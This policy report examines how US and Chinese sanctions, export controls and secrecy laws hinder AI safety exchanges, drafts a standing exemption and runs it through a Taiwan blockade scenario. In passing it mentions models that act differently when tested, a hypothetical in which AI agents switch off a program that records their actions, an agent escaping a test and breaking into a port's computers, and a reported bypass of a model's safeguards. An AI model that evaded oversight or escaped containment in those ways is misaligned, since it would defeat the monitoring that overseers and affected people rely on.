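In September 2025, BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. It suspended this change, known as the Affiliates Rule, that November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. If the rule returns, an American university will have to find out who owns a Chinese company before sending its laboratory anything unpublished.

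China's side of the truce runs out at about the same time. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a two-month extension from November 10. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also extended, for the same period, its suspension of a ban on trade and new investment that it had imposed on 11 American organizations. Both governments have suspended their restrictions rather than repealed them, so if they are quarreling in January, the restrictions will return automatically.

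### The rule on remote computing

Scientists running an experiment together may need to use the same computers. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore rent time abroad on chips they were not allowed to import.

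BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows the center will supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 chip rates about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Many safety experiments would need far fewer, but the threshold seems to apply to the total computing power a data center, or a group of linked centers, supplies to such customers. An experiment on fifty chips could therefore need a license if the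 same center also rents a thousand to a Chinese retailer.

It is also unclear whether a Chinese university counts as a company under the rule. A cautious data center operator will probably assume it does. Centers that were already above the threshold have ninety days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because it thought they posed less of a threat to national security. One could make the same argument for many safety tests, but neither BIS's summary of the rule nor the two law firms mention an exemption for safety research.

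Where the computers are makes a large difference:

- **China.** A center there would need a license for the chips. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before that it presumed refusal.
- **Singapore.** It would be a natural neutral host, but under the November rule advanced chips sent there need a license too, unless they are going to a company with its headquarters in the United States. A Chinese organization can't avoid the controls by setting up its own center there either. Greenberg Traurig (2026), another law firm, notes that the license requirement follows such organizations wherever they are.
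- **The United States.** No chips have to cross a border. BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export, as long as they can't download it and don't get any code, license key or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows this position without overturning it.

Legally, the easiest arrangement is probably for a Chinese team to send questions to a model on an American server and read its answers. But the Chinese scientists would have to trust a server that their rivals control and could switch off.

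The November rule also abolished a control on AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which BIS had adopted in January 2025 but never enforced. Export law might now allow an American company to send its best model to a Chinese university that is not on any list. The company's own interests make that very unlikely, and BIS can intervene quickly. In August 2022, it told Nvidia by letter that certain chips now needed a license for China, weeks before it published a general rule.

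### If the partner's assets were frozen

No leading Chinese AI laboratory appears to be under a US asset freeze. If OFAC imposed one, Americans could still read the laboratory's published papers, because Congress exempted published information from the president's emergency powers. But they could not pay the laboratory, host a workshop for it or give it computing time. A workshop organizer could not count on OFAC's license for NGOs.

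An organizer who excludes the frozen laboratory to comply with US law could be sued in China. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets a Chinese organization sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against it. This is a serious threat to a company with business in China but a minor one to a small American charity.

### Chinese law

China restricts technology exports under two systems. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items, and treats giving a controlled item to a foreigner as an export, even inside China. A separate catalogue lists other technologies that companies may export only with approval. An exporter of these needs one approval, which can take thirty working days, before it starts serious negotiations, and another after it signs a contract. The government added voice interfaces and recommendation algorithms to the catalogue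 in August 2020, when the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell. The catalogue does not appear to include general methods for testing AI safety.

The rules on data include an exemption for research. China's data laws of 2021 require a security assessment before anyone sends "important data" or large amounts of personal information abroad. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, exempted data from academic cooperation that contains neither. A table of test scores should qualify, but conversations between a chatbot and its real users probably would not. The exemption has no expiry date, though the regulator wrote it alone, and officials decide which data are important. (The United States has its own limits, since a Justice Department rule of 2025 restricts sending health records and other sensitive personal data about large numbers of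 Americans to China.)

Another Chinese rule could block an urgent warning. Since September 2021, it has barred people who find an undisclosed security flaw in software or network equipment from reporting it to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a flaw in an American company's software, the laboratory could tell that company, but not an American university or the US government. American controls on hacking tools, by contrast, exempt disclosing flaws and responding to incidents.

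The state secrets law is vaguer. It covers science and technology along with defense and diplomacy, and in 2024 lawmakers extended it to "work secrets," which are not state secrets but could still cause harm if they leaked. A 2023 revision extended the counterespionage law to documents and data "related to national security and interests." These rules are so broad that a scientist often can't tell in advance whether an unpublished result is safe to discuss. The sensible course is to ask the employer for permission, but the employer has little to gain by giving it.

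People with access to secrets need permission to leave China, and the government can stop any citizen from leaving on national security grounds. Staff at public universities also usually need their employer's approval for work trips abroad.

An overseas nonprofit without a registered office in China needs a Chinese partner to hold an event there, and the partner must notify the police at least fifteen days beforehand. Exchanges between universities and scientific institutes come under other rules, so an American university could probably hold a workshop in Beijing more easily than an American AI safety charity could.

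### Five kinds of exchange

The table applies only when neither side is under an asset freeze. An "ordinary" partner is a Chinese organization that is not on the Entity List.

| Exchange | US law, ordinary partner | US law, partner on the Entity List | Chinese law | One act that would end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public workshop | Free | Free | Free, apart from travel approval | Beijing tells its researchers not to attend |
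| Private meeting of scientists | Free for research they mean to publish | Free for research they mean to publish | Free if they discuss no secrets, apart from travel approval | Either government stops the visitors from traveling |
| Sharing test methods | Usually free | Free if meant for publication; otherwise needs a license, which BIS will probably refuse | Usually free | For unpublished methods, BIS lists the partner |
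| Sharing test results on an unreleased model | Scores usually free; technical detail may need a license | Scores probably free; technical detail in effect barred | Needs permission if secret; barred for some software flaws | Either government classifies the results |
| Joint experiments on shared computers | Remote use of a US server probably free; chips or controlled code sent abroad need a license | In effect barred if the partner needs chips or unpublished code | Needs permission for important data or much personal data | BIS lists the partner |

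If the US imposed an asset freeze on the partner, all five exchanges would be illegal for Americans without OFAC's permission, but both sides could still read each other's published work.

Researchers can avoid most of the American restrictions by publishing their work. This works well for test methods, which improve when more people use them, but not for discoveries that are too dangerous to publish, such as a simple way to bypass the safeguards on many models. The other country's developers need to hear about such a discovery quickly and privately, and US export law offers the least protection for that kind of message. An organization on the Entity List could not receive the details without a license, even if its own model had the same weakness.

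The restrictions in the table are all national. None comes from a UN asset freeze, which either country could veto, so Resolution 2664 gives these exchanges no direct protection. Copying its wording into US sanctions law would not help much either, because export controls would stay in place. To protect the last three exchanges in the table, BIS would have to change its rules, and China would have to exempt the same work from its rules on technology, data and secrets.

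### How much the law matters

In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, nearly lost many of its Chinese participants over a misreading of US law. It announced that it would stop accepting papers from organizations under US sanctions. This would have excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The California foundation that runs the conference said it had to obey US law.

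The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes the association's complaint that the policy "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges." Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS reversed the policy on March 27, the same week it announced it, and apologized for what it called an error.

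According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the policy had mistakenly linked to an OFAC page that covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. Huawei and SMIC, for example, are on a Treasury list that stops Americans from investing in their shares but does not freeze their assets. Neither government had passed a new law or sanctioned anyone that week. The disruption came from the organizers' excessive caution and the association's angry response.

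Universities can be too cautious as well. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the exemption for fundamental research does not cover work done outside the United States or with listed organizations. BIS's text contains neither limit. The first limit may come from the separate rules on arms exports, which confine the exemption to American universities. The second makes sense if the partner is under an asset freeze. But a professor who followed this guidance might turn down a lawful project with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

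The Chinese government can also discourage contact without a formal ban. In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, out of concern that they might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. Such advice is harder to challenge than a law because there is no published text and nobody to appeal to.

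The US government has similar freedom over visas. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields." By August President Trump was saying that the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, although Congress had not changed the law since May. American courts rarely review a consulate's refusal of a visa, so organizers can lose a workshop's Chinese speakers a week before it opens without ever learning the reason.

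Nobody appears to have counted how many AI safety exchanges each of these obstacles has prevented, but the law seems to matter least for workshops and private meetings. Those are more likely to fail because of visa problems, official disapproval or nervous employers. The first obstacle to sharing test results on an unreleased model is usually the company that owns it, which may not want its American competitors to see the results either. The law is probably the main barrier only for joint experiments, because governments control the chips, code and data involved. An exemption would therefore remove the most obstacles from joint experiments, which hardly exist yet, and far fewer from the meetings that scientists already hold.

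## What a standing exemption for AI safety exchanges would have to contain

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to adapt the humanitarian exemption to AI safety, so the draft in this section is this report's own. The nearest published idea concerns the tests that American AI companies run to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) proposes a standing exception to export licensing for approved organizations, perhaps with staff screening, record-keeping and audits. Many of the best testers are foreigners, and a company's staff may need an export license to discuss with a British colleague in San Francisco how a model proposed to weaponize anthrax. Getting the license can take a month or more, but the company usually wants the tests finished within weeks.

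OpenAI proposed something similar to the White House in October 2025, asking for general authorizations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licenses. Neither proposal would make contact with China much easier, since Bloomfield and colleagues suggest the exception might cover only people from low-risk countries.

### Draft wording

The draft below carries over the main parts of Resolution 2664. The United States and China could each put it into their own law.

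| Part | Draft wording |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted activity | An eligible organization may share safety information, hold or attend a safety meeting, and pay the ordinary costs of either, despite any asset freeze, export control or restriction on sending data abroad. No authority may penalize or obstruct it for doing so. |
| Safety information | This means (a) warnings about AI accidents, misuse and failed safeguards; (b) definitions, risk thresholds and procedures for testing and reporting; (c) methods of checking claims about AI systems; and (d) results of safety tests. It excludes model weights, training code, chips, instructions for making weapons, and techniques for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. A warning may still include what a developer needs to fix a failed safeguard. |
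| Eligible organizations | Any organization on the joint register, with its staff and the banks, carriers and venues that serve it. An organization already under sanctions may only give and receive warnings. One that a government sanctions later keeps its full rights for 180 days. |
| Conditions | Participants make reasonable efforts to minimize any gain in AI capability. Except for urgent warnings, they write down beforehand why they expect the gain in safety to be larger. |
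| Reporting | Once a year the register's secretariat publishes the number and subjects of exchanges, any known misuse and any obstacles. It does not name participants. |
| Future measures | The exemption has no end date. It applies to every later measure of the kinds named above unless that measure expressly excludes it. |
| Other permissions | Nothing here narrows what the law already allows. |

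Resolution 2664 exempts humanitarian aid only from asset freezes. The draft also covers export controls and data rules, because an American company would otherwise need a license to send unpublished details of a flaw to a partner on the Entity List. The draft's ban on obstruction also settles whether a state that "permits" a payment can still demand a license for it, which the Security Council left open.

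The draft does not cover visas, because governments rarely give up control over who enters the country, and scientists who can't get a visa can meet online or in a third country. The draft also leaves out joint experiments, which need chips or code and would be better suited to case-by-case approval. OFAC's license for NGOs similarly authorizes six fields of work in advance and leaves other projects, such as clearing landmines, to individual applications, according to the eCFR.

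The clause on other permissions protects exchanges that are already legal. Scientists can already share most safety research that they intend to publish, but a cautious university lawyer might read a list of permitted exchanges as a ban on everything else.

### Who would be on the register

The Security Council could identify aid groups by their place in UN response plans. AI safety has no such system, so someone would have to build a register. It could start from the contributor list of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the successor to the 2025 document. More than a hundred people from thirteen countries contributed, including staff of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group and Huawei. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, supplied four of the secretariat's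 seven members. Both governments might accept it as keeper of the register.

The official bodies are harder to match because China has no single agency like Britain's AI Security Institute. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as the country's counterpart to such institutes. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, identifies other government-linked institutions that do similar work.

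If either government could veto the other's nominees, it could keep the register nearly empty. A safer rule would let each government name a fixed number of organizations, say thirty, that the other must accept. One of them might be a front for an intelligence service, but the exemption would not oblige anyone to talk to it.

Without the 180-day rule, a government could end the exemption for any partner by putting it on a sanctions list. The rule on warnings deals with companies such as Zhipu, which is already on the Entity List and whose models may have the same weaknesses as American ones.

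### The meaning of "safety"

"AI safety" has no core that everyone accepts, whereas a bank and an aid agency would agree that food and clean water meet basic human needs, even if they may disagree about a school. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers loss of control and biological weapons, but also fake sexual images and chatbots' effects on mental health. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes starting official talks with a much shorter list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

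The word "safety" has also become political. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets such changes as a shift from a danger countries share to an advantage each wants for itself. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a literal Chinese translation of an exemption for "AI safety" could cover more than the English text.

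For these reasons the draft lists four kinds of information instead of relying on the word "safety". A list is easier for a bank or a customs officer to apply, but it goes out of date. A list from 2022 would probably have left out tests for whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, although this behavior is now a serious problem for evaluators. The two governments would need a way to add topics, and they might not agree on any when relations are poor.

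### Which topics leak least

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of what rivals can safely discuss. It finds that cooperation can backfire in four ways, by advancing dangerous AI abilities everywhere, helping the rival more than oneself, exposing secrets, or letting the rival do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It compares four areas of work and rates protocols and verification as less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations.

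| Area | Why cooperation can be safe | What can go wrong | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Both sides write down what they already know | A government may push for standards that favor its own companies | Covered |
| Verification, such as proving how much computing power a developer used | It confirms a claim and adds no new ability | Inspectors may learn about chips and security systems | Covered |
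| Evaluations | They measure a model and don't improve it | Testers may reveal weapons knowledge or ways to get more out of a model | Results and general procedures only |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | Some testing software is already public | A rival can use computing power for almost anything | Mostly excluded |

Evaluations are risky partly because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a tester who shares a new way to do this may improve the rival's model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step," which raised scores on many tasks. Developers later built this technique into some products.

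The Open Skies Treaty is a useful precedent for verification. It let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. Inspectors could likewise check a claim chosen in advance, such as the number of chips in a data center, without examining everything else there.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes that incident reporting and risk management are safer subjects for talks than technical methods. The United States might gain more from those talks than China, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time already required some form of incident reporting.

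The safest topics to discuss may not be the most useful. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control, could be among the most valuable results of talks. MacCarthy and Schonander also put testing near the center of their agenda. As a compromise, the draft lets testers share their results and general procedures but not the techniques that would most help a rival, though some results will be hard to interpret without them.

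### When safety work makes AI more capable

The humanitarian analogy is weakest on diversion. Flour stolen by an armed group can be eaten only once, but a rival that turns a safety method to another purpose can keep using it indefinitely, and nobody can take it back.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes models more useful. RAND notes that the same method could also train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. *Position* (2026) discusses alignment methods as tools for censorship, though it does not call for an end to alignment research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues more broadly that some techniques for making AI obey its developer increase the danger if that developer has bad intentions.

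Other safety work helps capability less directly. A test of whether a model can hack computers can also be used to train a model to hack. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Such designs would be especially valuable to Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips.

Better safeguards can also encourage people to use a dangerous technology more boldly. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. It later withheld the technology from Pakistan because, according to RAND, American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness once it had the links. Similarly, China might deploy an AI system in a missile unit sooner if the system were more reliable.

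As a rough test, Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The principle seems right, but nobody has a unit of safety with which to calculate such percentages, and the answer may depend on who uses the technique.

The draft therefore calls only for a written judgment before each exchange. *Misalignment or misuse?* similarly recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of how others could misuse the technique. Scientists who want an exchange to go ahead will tend to be optimistic about it, but their reasoning would at least be on record if something went wrong.

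Annual reporting would reveal less than it does for aid. An aid agency can notice that a truck is missing, but a laboratory can't tell whether a visitor used its idea to build a better weapon. Even ten years of reports might not show whether the exemption had done harm.

### Four legal forms

The same wording would last for very different lengths of time depending on where governments put it.

| Legal form | Who can end it | How fast | Cost of adopting it |
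| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency license | The agency that issued it | Same day | Low: some drafting and no vote |
| Statute | The legislature, or the president under a waiver | Usually months; same day under a waiver | High: a majority in Congress for something few voters want |
| Bilateral agreement with six months' notice | Either government | Six months on paper, at once in practice | Moderate: leaders' attention, and perhaps a concession |
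| Matching national laws tied to an international body | Each country for its own half; the body by ceasing to operate | Usually months | Very high: two laws and an agreed body |

An agency license would be the easiest exemption to create. The United States would need two, one from OFAC for asset freezes and one from BIS for export controls, and Chinese ministries would have to write their own. The weakness is that agencies can change the rules quickly. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Three days later, the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the order required a license before any transfer to any foreign person worldwide, reportedly because someone had found a way around the safeguards. The government restored foreign access to Fable on July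 1.

A statute takes much longer to pass and to repeal. The best American models are the emergency powers act's exemption for published information and the sixty-day notice rule for food and medicine. Congress is an unpromising place to start because some members want tougher limits on China's access to American technology. China's National People's Congress could quickly pass a matching law if the Communist Party's leaders wanted one, but it could repeal the law just as quickly, so a Chinese statute would add less protection than an American one.

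A bilateral agreement could build on existing US-China talks. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, but they agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI-related communication (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)). The two sides set the next round for November (Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), quoting Reuters). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. As of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

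Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders who endorse talks without capable agencies behind them will get "a channel rather than a process." A channel between officials also leaves a legal gap, because a company will usually discover a failed safeguard first and may need permission to give a foreign developer the details. The draft exemption could be an annex to the agreement that sets up the channel.

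Notice periods have a mixed record. The US and Soviet navies kept observing their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which required six months' notice to leave, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But in February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving a treaty on intermediate-range missiles and suspended its own obligations immediately. An agreement that a president makes without Congress also can't override a statute, and an American bank would check OFAC's rules before the agreement.

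Matching laws could apply to any exchange that an agreed international body registers. The United States already does something similar for aid. Covington's *US issues new and revised humanitarian general licenses* (2023) describes a group of OFAC licenses that cover the official business of bodies such as the UN. If a UN agency on OFAC's list held an AI safety workshop, such a license might already protect it from some asset freezes. A larger role for the UN is unlikely, though. China Focus reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A small secretariat in Singapore would be easier to accept.

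The main strength of the UN exemption is that any permanent member can veto its repeal. None of these four forms has that protection, because the United States and China could each end its own half of the arrangement.

### A blockade of Taiwan

Suppose that China blockades Taiwan and both governments impose new restrictions within ten days. The order against Anthropic's models shows that this pace is realistic.

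- **Day 1.** China announces the blockade.
- **Day 3.** The US president declares a new emergency, and OFAC freezes the assets of fifty Chinese organizations, including an AI company on the joint register.
- **Day 5.** BIS suspends its license exceptions for China.
- **Day 7.** Beijing forbids Chinese organizations to send technical data to Americans and tells scientists not to travel.
- **Day 10.** Washington bars Chinese users from American cloud computers.

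Two exchanges are at stake. One is a safety workshop due to open in Singapore on day 12. The other is a warning to American companies. On day 8, the frozen Chinese AI company discovers that AI agents can switch off a widely used program that records what they do, and it wants to alert the American companies that rely on the program.

| Legal form | Legal position on day 10 | The workshop | The warning |
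| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency license | BIS has suspended its part, and OFAC's does not cover the new freeze | Cancelled | Blocked on both sides |
| US statute | In force, unless the president has a wartime waiver | Americans may go, but the Chinese stay home | Americans may receive it, but China forbids sending it |
| Bilateral agreement | In force on paper, but either side may have suspended it | Probably cancelled | Possible through officials, with delays |
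| Matching laws and an international body | In force in both countries | Perhaps online | Lawful through the secretariat |

OFAC's license would not cover a sanctions regime created on day 3, whatever the draft says about future measures, so OFAC would not have to revoke it. To exempt AI safety exchanges from the new sanctions, OFAC would have to write a new license in the middle of a blockade. It might instead allow a couple of weeks to wind down existing projects, as it did for academic exchanges with Iran in August 2026.

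A statute would cover the new freeze automatically, because Congress can limit powers that the president has not yet used. But if Congress copied the wartime waiver from the law on food and medicine, the president might be able to use it on the first day. To survive this scenario, the statute would have to omit the waiver, and many members of Congress would refuse to vote for it without one.

If Washington gave notice on day 1, the bilateral agreement would stay in force until about day 180. That could help officials who want to keep the channel open. The Chinese company could report the flaw to its own government, which might pass it on or first consider whether the flaw was useful.

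Under the matching laws, Beijing's day 7 order would not apply to the warning unless the order expressly excluded the exemption. The company could send the details to the secretariat in Singapore, which would pass them to registered American companies. But a Chinese official could still persuade the company to keep quiet with a single phone call.

The exemption does little for the workshop in any form, because the draft cannot make anyone travel. It helps the warning more, because the warning requires only an email and permission to send it.

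Matching laws would protect the warning best, but they are the least likely to be in place when the blockade begins. Suppose, as a pure guess, that the two governments have a 40 percent chance of adopting agency licenses within five years, and that the licenses would have a 10 percent chance of protecting the warning. The overall chance of protection is then 4 percent (0.4 × 0.1). If matching laws have a 3 percent chance of adoption and a 70 percent chance of working, their overall chance is about 2 percent. Negotiators could improve on both figures by starting with licenses and then trying to add notice periods and statutes while relations are calm.

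### Is contact worth protecting in a crisis?

The argument for the exemption is that a warning matters more during a blockade than at ordinary times. Both militaries might be rushing AI systems into use with less testing. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese port's computers, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an attack. The Chinese side would be more likely to believe an explanation from someone it already knew. RAND finds that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

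Governments can also agree to the exemption more easily in calm times, when neither has to release a frozen asset or lift a sanction. Once a blockade has started, any official who proposes the exemption will seem to be doing the enemy a favor.

The exemption can't be relied on to stop a determined government. A government may agree to it easily because it doesn't expect to have to honor it, and since either side can withdraw without the other's consent, it may do so when honoring the exemption becomes harder. But in the first ten days of a crisis, most of the damage to AI safety exchanges would probably be accidental. With the exemption in place, somebody would have to decide to stop safety warnings and put that decision in writing.

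The objection about leverage is harder to dismiss. A government facing a blockade wants every form of pressure short of war, and a promise to continue safety exchanges removes one. Governments may also be able to trade safety cooperation for concessions. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact. If each side would make concessions for cooperation, guaranteeing it in advance gives away something valuable.

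Sheehan rejects that kind of bargain because safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed. Governments would also keep stronger forms of pressure. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls on China and sees no conflict between those controls and AI safety talks.

These replies seem sufficient for warnings about flaws, because a government that refuses to send or receive such warnings leaves its own companies exposed to those flaws. The replies are weaker for test methods, because the United States leads in safety research and China would lose more if sharing stopped. Mutual benefit also doesn't guarantee restraint, since China suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 even though both countries had reasons to continue them.

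Intelligence services would also be interested in these exchanges. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials recommend talks partly because they offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can infer that the talks would help the US gather intelligence. During a blockade, knowing how an opponent's AI systems fail could help in planning a cyberattack.

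The exchange is partly meant to provide this insight. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume the worst and race harder. The exemption doesn't force anyone to reveal anything, so a laboratory could keep quiet about failures in military systems. In a crisis, both sides would probably withhold much more, and the exchanges would shrink to flaws that their systems share. A company that reports such a flaw gives away less than it seems to, because its rival's engineers may find the same weakness in their own systems.
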